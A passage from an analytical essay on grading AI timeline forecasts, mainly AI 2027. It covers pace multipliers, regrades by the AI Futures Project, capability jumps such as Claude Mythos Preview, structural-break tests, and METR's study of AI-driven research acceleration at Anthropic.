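Nobody defined in advance what would count as a new paradigm, so this part of Yudkowsky's forecast is best recorded as unresolved. So far, he has been right that Cotra's dates were too late. The blogger Nostalgebraist also found a real weakness for a partly wrong reason. He argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two uncertain assumptions. He mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, but that assumption has mattered little. He added, almost as an aside, that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was based on a single paper.

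The reason behind a predicted date matters to anyone who acts on the forecast. Someone who accepted both Yudkowsky's early date and his account of how it would come about might have spent these years watching for a new kind of AI and paid less attention to the data centres and steadily improving algorithms that were bringing the date closer.

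## Measuring how fast events move relative to a scenario

When some of a scenario's predictions come true late and others early, a grader can still estimate a single figure for how fast events are moving overall relative to the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this for *AI 2027* with a four-step method. The forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates their speed relative to the scenario and adjusts the remaining dates.

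The pace multiplier is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as predicted. The check on direction has to come first, because the multiplier is meaningless if events are not moving in the direction the scenario described.

### Two ways to calculate a pace

A grader can compare amounts of progress or amounts of time:

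- Gain ratio = (observed level − starting level) ÷ (level predicted for today − starting level)
- Time ratio = time the scenario needed to reach a level ÷ time reality needed to reach it

The two ratios agree if the scenario predicted a straight line. Suppose it predicted that a benchmark score would rise steadily from 40% to 60% in ten months, and the actual score after ten months is 50%. The score rose 10 points instead of 20, so the gain ratio is 10/20, or 0.5. It took ten months to reach 50% instead of the predicted five, so the time ratio is 5/10, which is also 0.5.

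The gain ratio and the time ratio differ when the forecast is a curve. In the earlier example, the forecaster expected a one-hour time horizon to double every four months, reaching eight hours after a year, but it reached only four. The gain was three hours instead of seven, so the gain ratio is 3/7, or 0.43. The forecast had reached four hours by month eight, so the time ratio is 8/12, or 0.67. Counting the gain in doublings (two out of three) also gives 0.67. For anything that grows exponentially, a gain ratio in raw units makes progress that is behind the forecast look slower than it is.

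The time ratio is the natural measure for correcting a scenario's dates, but the grader needs the scenario's whole path to calculate it, and scenarios often give only a few points on it.

### Two predictions worked through

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, so progress was 0.19 times as fast as predicted.

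Dividing the levels instead, 74.5 by 85, gives 0.88, which looks like a near success mostly because the score was already high when the forecasters started. If AI had made no progress at all, the ratio would still have been 72/85, or 0.85.

The 0.19 isn't very reliable either. According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. If the scenario's path was a straight line from 3 April to the end of August, it passed 80.9% after about 103 days, while the actual best score took 272 days to get there. That makes the pace 0.38, twice the August figure. One or two new models can change the result that much within a few months.

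The median respondent to the AI 2025 survey was also too optimistic about this benchmark. The gain ratio for that forecast is 0.78 when measured from the score shown in the survey, or 0.56 when measured from the higher score that o3 reached soon afterwards.

Part of the shortfall may come from the test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the harder problems and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved everything else would score only about 84%, unless it passed some of the faulty tests by luck or because it had seen the answers in training.

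The valuation item is easier to measure in time. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario has the leading company reach $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it in October. The predicted rise took two months and the actual rise took six, so the time ratio is 0.33. Because the period is so short, the ratio can be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.49, depending on which days in June and October the grader uses. Lifland has since given the figure as 44%.

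A gain ratio calculated in June could easily have been zero, because a private company's official valuation changes only when investors buy shares. In October the gain ratio looks better than the time ratio. If the scenario's valuation doubled steadily from $500 billion in June 2025 to $1 trillion in April 2026, it would have been about $660 billion in October. OpenAI's actual rise from $300 billion to $500 billion was 65% of the predicted rise from $300 billion to $660 billion, measured as proportional growth.

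By the spring of 2026, Lifland thought valuations were about on trend. He was using prices on secondary markets, where people trade existing shares and where both OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $1 trillion. OpenAI's valuation based on official funding rounds was $852 billion. Whoever writes the resolution criteria for a valuation forecast should specify which price counts.

### The February 2026 grades

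Lifland and Kokotajlo applied the method to 15 numerical predictions, using data up to the end of 2025, and concluded that progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The main results varied widely.

| Measure | Result by the end of 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.5% by mid-2025, against 85% predicted | 0.19 (gain ratio) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in October, against June predicted | 0.44 |
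| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | About $20 billion, against $18 billion predicted | Slightly ahead |
| 80% time horizon | Depends on which predicted curve the grader uses | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| AI's effect on the speed of software research | About the level they had originally assumed for early 2025 | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Mostly as predicted | Mostly near 1 |

The 65% figure summarises category averages that range from 58% to 66%, depending on whether they use means or medians. The 15 single predictions had a mean of 75% but a median of 84%, which suggests that a few very slow items pulled the mean down.

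The seven items about computing power raise the single-prediction averages. If those seven averaged 0.95, the other eight would average only about 0.58, given the overall mean of 0.75. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave computing power less weight because they were mostly unsure how capable an AI it would produce, and they could check capability directly with measures such as benchmarks and revenue.

Even among the computing items, one was doubtful. Their best guess was that no leading company had carried out a training run substantially larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025, two months before the scenario. If so, the size of the largest training run had barely grown. They said they were extremely unsure, since companies keep these figures secret.

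### How the baseline changes the grade

The time-horizon item has two grades because the AI Futures Project had two curves. The graph it originally shared with the scenario contained an error. Against that curve, METR's measurements of the 80% horizon were moving at 0.66 times the predicted pace. Against a corrected curve, the same measurements were moving at 1.04 times the predicted pace. The corrected curve is a central example of the runs in which the project's April 2025 model produced a superhuman coder in March 2027. If, for example, both figures were ratios of predicted to elapsed time after nine months, the corrected curve would have reached the observed horizon after 9.4 months and the erroneous curve after 5.9.

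A strict grader of the published forecast should use 0.66, the figure from the erroneous curve, because people who saw the original graph relied on that curve. Someone judging the model behind the forecast should use 1.04, the figure from the corrected curve, provided the forecasters can show that this curve follows from the model as it stood in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo published both, and added that their newer model would have given something in between.

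The problem grows as the curves extend. For the end of 2026, the old model's central curve gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. A curve built by hand in the newer model to match the scenario's speed gives about a year, or 2,000 hours, which is four doublings longer. One reader asked which was the actual prediction. The question is reasonable because a single measurement could be ahead of one curve and far behind the other.

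The baseline also caused the worst grade in February, which was for the scenario's prediction of how much AI would speed up a company's software research as a whole. This speedup is smaller than the speedup in coding alone. Lifland and Kokotajlo had no direct measurements of it, and when they wrote the scenario they overestimated how much AI was already helping. METR then published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The trial led Lifland and Kokotajlo to lower their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their old estimate for the beginning.

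Revising the starting estimate can change a forecast's grade. Suppose a forecaster believes in April that AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.2, and predicts 1.5 for December, a gain of 0.3. Later evidence suggests that the April figure was really 1.0 and that December's is 1.25. The actual gain is 0.05 when measured from the original April estimate, a pace of 0.17, but 0.25 when measured from the revised one, a pace of 0.83.

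The AI Futures Project told a reader that grading from the old starting point was "arguably" too harsh. Kokotajlo later described the result as a line that had about the expected slope but sat lower than expected. If so, treating 0.17 as a speed would wrongly stretch a predicted two years to almost 12. A line that sits too low is late by a roughly constant amount, so the grader should add that delay to later dates instead of dividing predicted durations by 0.17. The delay is still a forecasting error, because AI was further from automating research than the scenario's readers would have believed.

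### From a pace to a date

Dividing the time from publication to each event by the relative pace of progress gives the corrected dates. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the takeoff (the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence) lasts from January to December 2027, or from 21 to about 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would start after 21/0.65 = 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 33/0.65 = 51 months, in mid-2029. It would last about 18 months instead of 12.

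| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 0.84 (median of single predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 (mean of single predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 (headline figure) | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.58 (lowest category average) | April 2028 | December 2029 |

The choice of average alone moves the end of the takeoff by 17 months.

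The division assumes that the whole scenario is running slow by the same proportion, which may be wrong. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the results due in August had arrived by the end of September, and concluded that progress was about a month behind. If that month was a one-off delay, the events predicted for January 2027 would move to February. But a commenter reasoned that four months of predicted progress had taken five, a pace of 0.8, and applied that pace to the rest of the scenario, which moved the same events to June 2027.

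The assumption of a constant pace also fails if the inputs to research start growing more slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected companies to add computing power and researchers more slowly in later years. They adjusted their model until its takeoff fell on the stretched dates, then added the expected slowdown, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their model left out the possibility that AI would also speed up chip design, which would make the dates earlier.

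Feedback causes a deeper problem. If AI speeds up AI research, the grades for 2025 come mostly from a period when humans did nearly all the work, while the takeoff depends on how much AI helps later. Suppose a scenario has human researchers make one unit of progress a month for 20 months, after which AI makes research four times as fast and the remaining 40 units take ten months. In reality, the researchers make 0.65 units a month, so they need 31 months to cover the first 20 units. What happens next depends on a number that nobody has yet been able to measure:

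| Speedup once AI takes over | Time for the last 40 units | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 31 months | 62 months |
| Fourfold, as in the scenario | 15 months | 46 months |
| Eightfold | 8 months | 38 months |

The pace stays at 0.65 to the end only in the fourfold case. The blogger Zvi similarly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a small change in the acceleration can move the dates a great deal in forecasts of accelerating growth.

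A commenter on another assessment of *AI 2027* put this objection more bluntly. He argued that the scenario is two stories, one in which things carry on normally until early 2027 and one in which AI suddenly takes over most office work, and that getting the first right is no evidence for the second. That goes too far, because the second story would be much less plausible if AI had made no progress on coding by now, and evidence of AI speeding up research can appear well before the takeoff. Lifland has argued that such evidence will exist but will need careful interpretation. He and Kokotajlo had already guessed in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with high confidence whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

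### The August 2026 regrade

By August, the estimate was higher. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. At Kokotajlo's working figure of 75%, they expected the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and at 60% it would come in early 2028. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches this milestone around the end of 2026, a few months before its superhuman coder. That fits their description of the superhuman coder as somewhat stronger. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, which becomes autumn 2027 at the same 75% pace.

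Some of the rise from 65% to 70–90% probably came from faster progress, but the list of items had also changed. The later assessment left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. It also left out the computing budget of the leading Chinese company, for lack of data, and used separate estimates of how much AI was helping research inside and outside the companies, instead of one number for both.

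Dropping old items is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but one of the removed items, SWE-bench Verified, was among the slowest in the February grading. If it counted as 0.19 then, removing it alone would have raised the mean of the 15 single predictions from 0.75 to 0.79. Removing the computing items, which were mostly on pace, would have had the opposite effect. To measure how much the pace changed, a grader would need to score the same list on both dates.

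The largest error in August concerned public attention. The scenario predicted that AI would become more prominent in a survey, but the survey showed no increase. The forecasters wondered whether they had picked a bad measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader replied that the survey was more trustworthy than their impression, because the forecasters mostly hear from people who already care about AI. One forecaster accepted that a reader with no other evidence should believe the survey.

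They also came to think that public attention should not have been in the average. AI does not improve faster or slower because the public notices it, so the item belongs in a grade of the whole scenario but not in an estimate of its speed. Leaving it out would have given a higher pace and earlier dates. The argument is sound, but they made it after they knew the item had scored poorly, so it is better to sort items by purpose before grading them.

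The narrative results were mixed. The early-2026 section of *AI 2027*, "Coding Automation", held up very well, but the next one, "China Wakes Up", did not. In that section, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for computing power. By August 2026 the forecasters saw no sign of either, although they noted that they were not China experts. Some details were close. The scenario has China's best models about six months behind OpenBrain's, and the real gap was about four months based on ECI scores, though the forecasters suspected that this was too small because no Chinese model seemed as good as Claude Mythos Preview. The scenario's figure of 12% for China's share of the world's AI computing power still looked reasonable. The forecasters thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had weaker security than the scenario gives OpenBrain, which is supposed to be protected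 against criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

If politics follows technology, though, a delay in the scenario's technology should also delay its political events. The mid-2026 section is set about 15 months after publication, so at 75% of the predicted pace its events would happen after 20 months, in December 2026. Their absence in August therefore shows a delay of unknown length, and the prediction about China's behaviour has not yet failed. If they still haven't happened by the spring of 2027, a 75% pace will no longer explain their absence.

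### Five months ahead

In November, the project compared reality with the scenario in a different way and got a very different answer. Lifland and colleagues started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74.) The scenario reaches that acceleration five months later.

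The result surprised them. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

Reality can be behind a scenario on most measures but ahead on acceleration, because acceleration here means the current speed of progress, whereas a benchmark score or a revenue figure reflects all the progress made so far. Suppose a scenario predicts one unit of progress a month for 20 months, but actual progress is 0.8 units a month for 19 months and 1.7 units in the twentieth. The total is 16.9 units instead of 20, about 15% behind, while the current speed is 70% higher than predicted. Anyone who graded only the total would conclude that the scenario was too fast. Whether reality catches up depends on whether the new speed lasts.

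The measures also cover different companies and use different evidence. The revenue and valuation grades in February were for OpenAI, while METR studied Anthropic. The February grade of 0.17 was an educated guess about how much AI helped researchers, and the November figure is based on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving.

Above all, the November figure is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI caused 80% of it, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2. The scenario reaches that level by early 2026, when OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI, so reality would be most of a year behind. (The scenario treats a fourfold speedup in algorithms as roughly a doubling of overall progress, which makes a 50% speedup about 1.2.) At the upper end, AI would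 be speeding up progress 2.4-fold, and reality would be well over five months ahead. The 80% was also a guess. If progress doubled but AI caused only half of the acceleration, the factor falls to 1.4. Outsiders can't easily check these numbers because Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind METR's conclusions, as Zvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

OpenAI's figures for the same period look much less dramatic. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. If success falls with task length, as these figures suggest, the agents'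 80% time horizon on real research was still under two hours. The slower of the project's two curves puts it at 120 hours by the end of December, about six doublings higher.

OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. The Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers, so by this comparison OpenAI did not have one yet. The comparison is rough because the survey asked about research teams rather than software engineers. Still, 40% is remarkable given that coding AI was slowing some developers down in early 2025.

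### Objections and replies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam takes figures like OpenAI's as evidence that forecasters have been measuring the wrong thing, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark and real work is messy. He argues that both *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate how long a task AI can complete in real research, and that the gap is widening. He finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* predicts.

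This is a strong objection to using time horizons to date the automation of research. It is a weaker objection to the accuracy of the time-horizon forecast, which was about METR's tasks. OpenAI's figures may also be biased, because researchers decide which tasks to give agents. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, in which case success rates would understate the improvement. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company behind the "five months ahead" claim.

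Lifland and colleagues had already acknowledged in August that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, and they gave more weight to coding uplift and revenue. Coding uplift is closer to what they want to know, but most estimates come from people reporting their own productivity. One reader of the February grading noted that individual estimates for a single Anthropic model ranged from 30% to 700%. Revenue is easier to measure, but it also rises when a company devotes more of its computing power to customers.

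Another critic objected to the weights. He argued that AI's effect on research speed was the most important part of the scenario and had the worst grade, while the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this item differed from the others because they could not observe it and had mainly changed their minds about its starting level. They also pointed out that revenue, which reflects what customers find AI useful for, was further ahead of the scenario than it had been in the February grading. Revenue was still ahead that summer. The scenario has the leading company reach a yearly rate of $55 billion in 2026, and Reuters reported in August (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*) that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If the $55 billion was due at the end of December, revenue was growing at least 1.3 times as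 fast as predicted.

The critic is right about what matters for the date of a takeoff, but the research-speed item, which deserves the most weight, also has the worst data. A single average hides this. Reporting that item separately, with a range, would be more informative than giving it a large or small weight.

Readers also found problems that came from the forecasters grading themselves. One asked why the passages about Agent-1, OpenBrain's model of late 2025, were graded mostly correct when, going by the project's own graph, such a model seemed to need an 80% horizon of between a week and a month, far beyond that of any existing model. Another thought Lifland and Kokotajlo had been too generous in grading AI's ability to help with biological weapons "on track". They had cited the stricter safety levels that OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted, but Anthropic had said only that it could not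 rule out the need for its level, and OpenAI had said only that it expected future models to reach its own. A third pointed out that OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for months in the scenario, whereas in early 2026 the public seemed to get new coding agents about a month after the companies did. The AI Futures Project agreed and said it had forgotten to mention this.

These cases favour the forecasters, but they also made choices that went against them, using the lower of their averages and grading research speed from the old starting point. They published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and its result, which let a critic single out the worst one. An independent grader could score each item in it before seeing the forecasters' grades, then compare the two sets.

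## Testing whether a capability jump changes the trend

Lifland and colleagues judged reality to be five months ahead of *AI 2027* because progress at one company, Anthropic, seemed to have doubled in speed. The scenario's later dates depend heavily on whether that speed lasts. A single impressive model can't show whether it will, because a lucky result, a one-time gain and the start of a faster trend can all look the same at release.

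A capability jump is a larger improvement between successive AI systems than the previous trend predicts for the time between them. To find out whether a jump has changed the trend, a grader can calculate how many months of progress it equals at the earlier rate, check that it isn't an artifact of the measure, and write down what each possible explanation predicts for later systems. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a good practice case because seven months of later evidence now exist.

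### Measuring the jump in time

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compared jumps in very different technologies by calculating how many years of past progress each jump equaled. They extended each technology's earlier trend to the date of a new record, measured how far the record lay above the trend, and divided the difference by the earlier rate of progress.

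The world's longest bridge span, for example, grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York raised the record to 1,067 metres, about 495 metres more than expected from the trend. That extra length would have taken about 130 years to add at the old rate.

Grace and her colleagues looked at nearly forty trends and found ten events that were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, including that bridge, the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. That share is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps.

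Even after a jump of that size, the new rate of progress may take decades to become clear. When the Golden Gate Bridge extended the record to 1,280 metres in 1937, an observer could have calculated that it was now growing by 35 metres a year, nine times as fast as before. The record then grew by only 18 metres over the next 27 years.

For AI, the same calculation gives an answer in months. The Forecasting AI Futures blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. The blogger read two scores off Anthropic's chart by eye, about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, and about 161 for Mythos Preview two months later. On the old trend, two months would have added 2.6 points instead of 8. The other 5.4 points equal about a third of a year's progress at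 the old rate, so Mythos Preview was roughly four months ahead of trend. If each reading is off by a point, the lead could be from 2.6 to 5.7 months.

The eight months in the blog's title are based on a steeper estimate by Anthropic and include the two months that had passed anyway. The chart readings show about six months of progress in two months, which is a lead of about four months.

### Checking the measure

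A jump can come from how people measure progress, because a large gain in one field can raise Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) while other fields barely move. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which led the index at 166. The model scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Someone forecasting automated coding should check whether a jump also appears in the coding benchmarks.

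Anthropic's index also includes internal benchmarks that outsiders don't have. If a company works harder on the skills its own tests measure, even without meaning to, its scores on them will rise faster than its scores on other tests. Naam converted the Mythos Preview result to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive jump. But he reportedly used an AI model for the conversion, and Forecasting AI Futures found a score on his chart that did not match the published one.

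The dates also need checking, because companies choose when to announce a model. Anthropic had probably been using Mythos Preview internally for some time. If it was ready a month before the announcement, the same eight points came in one month, and the lead over the trend was five months instead of four. If Anthropic had waited until the middle of August to announce it, the score would have matched the old trend, with no visible jump.

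A real gain on benchmarks may also not carry over to other work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard the institute expects of an employee. The index may still have jumped, but a forecast about automating jobs needs evidence of how well models do the tasks in those jobs.

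### Four explanations and what they predict

A jump that passes these checks may still be noise. Scores scatter around any trend, and people write about the highest ones. If every release had a 5% chance of landing this far above the trend by luck, a dozen releases would include at least one such result 46% of the time.

The jump may also be a level shift, a one-time gain after which progress continues at its old rate. A company might get one by training an unusually large model. It may instead be a slope change, which is a lasting change in the rate itself. Finally, a new mechanism may be driving progress. If AI is doing a growing share of AI research, for example, the rate may keep rising.

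Here are the scores we would expect after Mythos Preview under each explanation, starting from the values read off the chart. The rates for the slope change and the new mechanism are only examples.

| Explanation | After 2 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: scores return to the old line | 158 | 163 | 171 |
| Level shift: 15.5 points a year from the new level | 164 | 169 | 177 |
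| Slope change: 28.8 points a year | 166 | 175 | 190 |
| New mechanism: 28.8 points a year at first, doubling yearly | 166 | 178 | 203 |

After two months, the paths for a level shift and a slope change are only two points apart, a gap that ordinary scatter could hide. After six months, they are more than six points apart. Distinguishing a rate that keeps rising from one that rose once takes longer, because those two paths are still within three points of each other after six months.

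Evidence about what caused a jump can help a grader judge whether the trend has changed before later scores can. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argued that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It tied the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. Companies could increase spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. Once it became a large part, it could grow only about as fast as the budgets themselves, so the essay predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. This explanation is useful because a grader can track the spending and check whether progress slows when predicted.

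### Testing for a break

Economists look for changes in a trend with structural-break tests. In Gregory Chow's 1960 version, the tester fits one straight line to all the data, then splits the data at some date and fits a separate line to each part. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the tester checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

Suppose an index has 14 scores, and the squared distances between the scores and a single line add up to 60. With two lines, they add up to 30. The second line adds two numbers, a level and a slope, so the error falls by 15 per added number. Dividing the remaining error of 30 by the 10 degrees of freedom (14 scores minus the four numbers that define two lines) gives 3. Dividing 15 by 3 gives an F statistic of 5. If the trend had not changed, F would exceed 4.1 only 5% of the time, so a tester who had picked the date in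 advance could reasonably claim a break.

A tester who looked at the chart first and split the data where it seemed to bend can't use that threshold, because that amounts to trying many dates and keeping the best one. With ten independent tries at a 5% risk each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real risk is lower than that, but it is well above 5%. Donald Andrews worked out corrected thresholds in 1993. In a large sample, with two numbers free to change and a search over the middle 70% of the data, F has to exceed about 5.9 instead of 3.0. An F of 5 would no longer count as a break. (Data with a steady upward trend, such as AI scores, need thresholds of their own.)

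Choosing the date afterwards also makes the break look bigger. Suppose new models come out every two months, the true trend is 15 points a year, and luck can move any score up or down by two points. One model scores two points below the trend and the next scores two points above it. The gain between them is 6.5 points instead of 2.5, or 39 points a year. Anyone who puts the break at the low score will report that progress is now 2.6 times as fast, although the trend hasn't changed.

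It is safer to take the date of the supposed jump from something other than the scores, such as the month a company adopted a new training method. If no such date exists, the tester can report the result for every plausible date, then see which result best fits the scores of later models.

### Two ratios for Mythos Preview

Anthropic published estimates for two break dates. With the break at Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, its index went from rising 15.5 points a year to rising 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. If some milestone lies 30 points beyond Mythos Preview, these rates give very different waits:

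| Rate after the jump | Wait for 30 more points |
|---|---|
| 15.5 points a year (old rate) | 23 months |
| 28.8 points a year (break at Opus 4.5) | 12.5 months |
| 67.4 points a year (break at Opus 4.6) | 5 months |

Much of the difference comes from spreading the same gain above the old trend over two different periods. Suppose Mythos Preview was five points above that trend. This would raise the yearly rate from 15.5 points to about 29 if spread over the nearly four and a half months since Opus 4.5, or to about 45 if spread over the two months since Opus 4.6. Anthropic's figure of 67.4 is higher still. At that rate, two months would add about 11 points rather than 8, so either the chart readings are off or the fitted line doesn't pass through Opus 4.6's score.

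With the later break, Mythos Preview was the only new score after the break, and a single score fits a level shift and a slope change equally well. Anthropic described the result as a slope change but acknowledged that it did not know whether the change would continue with future models.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend line. This shows that not every new Anthropic model is now far above trend, but it is weak evidence against a faster trend. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models larger than the Opus models. If so, Opus 4.7 may have continued the trend for its own class. Mythos Preview also could not have contributed much to a model that was finished at about the same time.

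Anthropic's account of the cause suggested a level shift. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant AI help, though it kept the details secret. A single research advance could have raised the level without making later advances come faster. Forecasting AI Futures also described the jump as probably an outlier. On the evidence available in April, a careful forecaster would have moved the forecast date of the 30-point milestone about four months earlier and given some probability to a much earlier date.

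### METR's study at Anthropic

METR published much better evidence on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and whether any bottleneck would stop it going further. Anthropic gave them scores for unreleased models, data on training methods, computing power and headcount, and about 15 interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

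METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In other words, the company had made about two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. The confidence interval covers chance variation in the scores, but it assumes that the method of analysis is right. When METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Applied to an old rate of 15.5 points a year, these ratios give the following waits for 30 points:

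| Estimate | Ratio to the old rate | Wait for 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 21 months |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 months |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 15 months |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 12 months |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 8 months |

The lowest estimate would mean that almost nothing had changed. METR's overall judgement was that, on well-specified tasks, the pace in October 2026 was roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025.

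The estimate of 1.4 comes from adding other companies' models to the same analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two readings. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores the misleading ones. A grader who can't tell which is right should keep both 1.4 and 1.9 in the forecast.

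A slow baseline growth rate would affect the main estimate in the same way. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 was unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 18 points a year instead of 15.5, the recent rate of about 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast.

#### A jump, a new slope, or both

METR had several models that came after Mythos Preview, so it could test explanations that nobody could tell apart in April. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, were unreleased and finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher than the acceleration of 1.7 that Anthropic had earlier reported in its Haiku 5.5 documentation because METR included newer, unreleased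 models.

Zvi accepts that someone who saw only the public models could have argued for a single step at Mythos Preview with no change in the rate, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. They don't rule out a step combined with a faster rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. At that rate, 30 more points would take about 14 months instead of 12.

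The steep estimate from April now looks too high. If Anthropic's index had risen at 15.5 points a year until February and 67.4 after that, its average rate from October 2025 to October 2026 would have been about 50, or 3.2 times the old rate. That is above the top of METR's interval. The April ratio of 1.86 is very close to METR's, but in April it was only one of several guesses that fitted the scores.

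#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from expanding its training compute faster than before. It guessed AI's share at about 80% for October 2026, but thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

Mythos Preview helps show why the share is hard to estimate. Anthropic says human researchers were responsible for the advance behind it. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic gained about 14 more points in a year than it would have on the old trend, and the Mythos Preview jump accounted for about five of them. If Anthropic's account is right, people produced more than a third of the year's extra progress. METR's guess can still be right, because AI was doing more of the work by October.

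Staff surveys are of limited use. In an informal poll in the spring, 130 Anthropic employees estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive as they would be without AI. By October, the average estimate for the company's best internal model was about 12 times. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company to the same degree.

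Converting such answers into a rate of overall progress adds another uncertainty. Anthropic estimated in the spring that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times what its staff reported. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, calculated that an uplift of 4 would make progress 1.75 times as fast. If the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, an uplift of 12 makes it 1.6 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate and 2.7 times as fast by Greenblatt's. METR's estimate lies between the two, so the poll is compatible with it but does little to confirm it.

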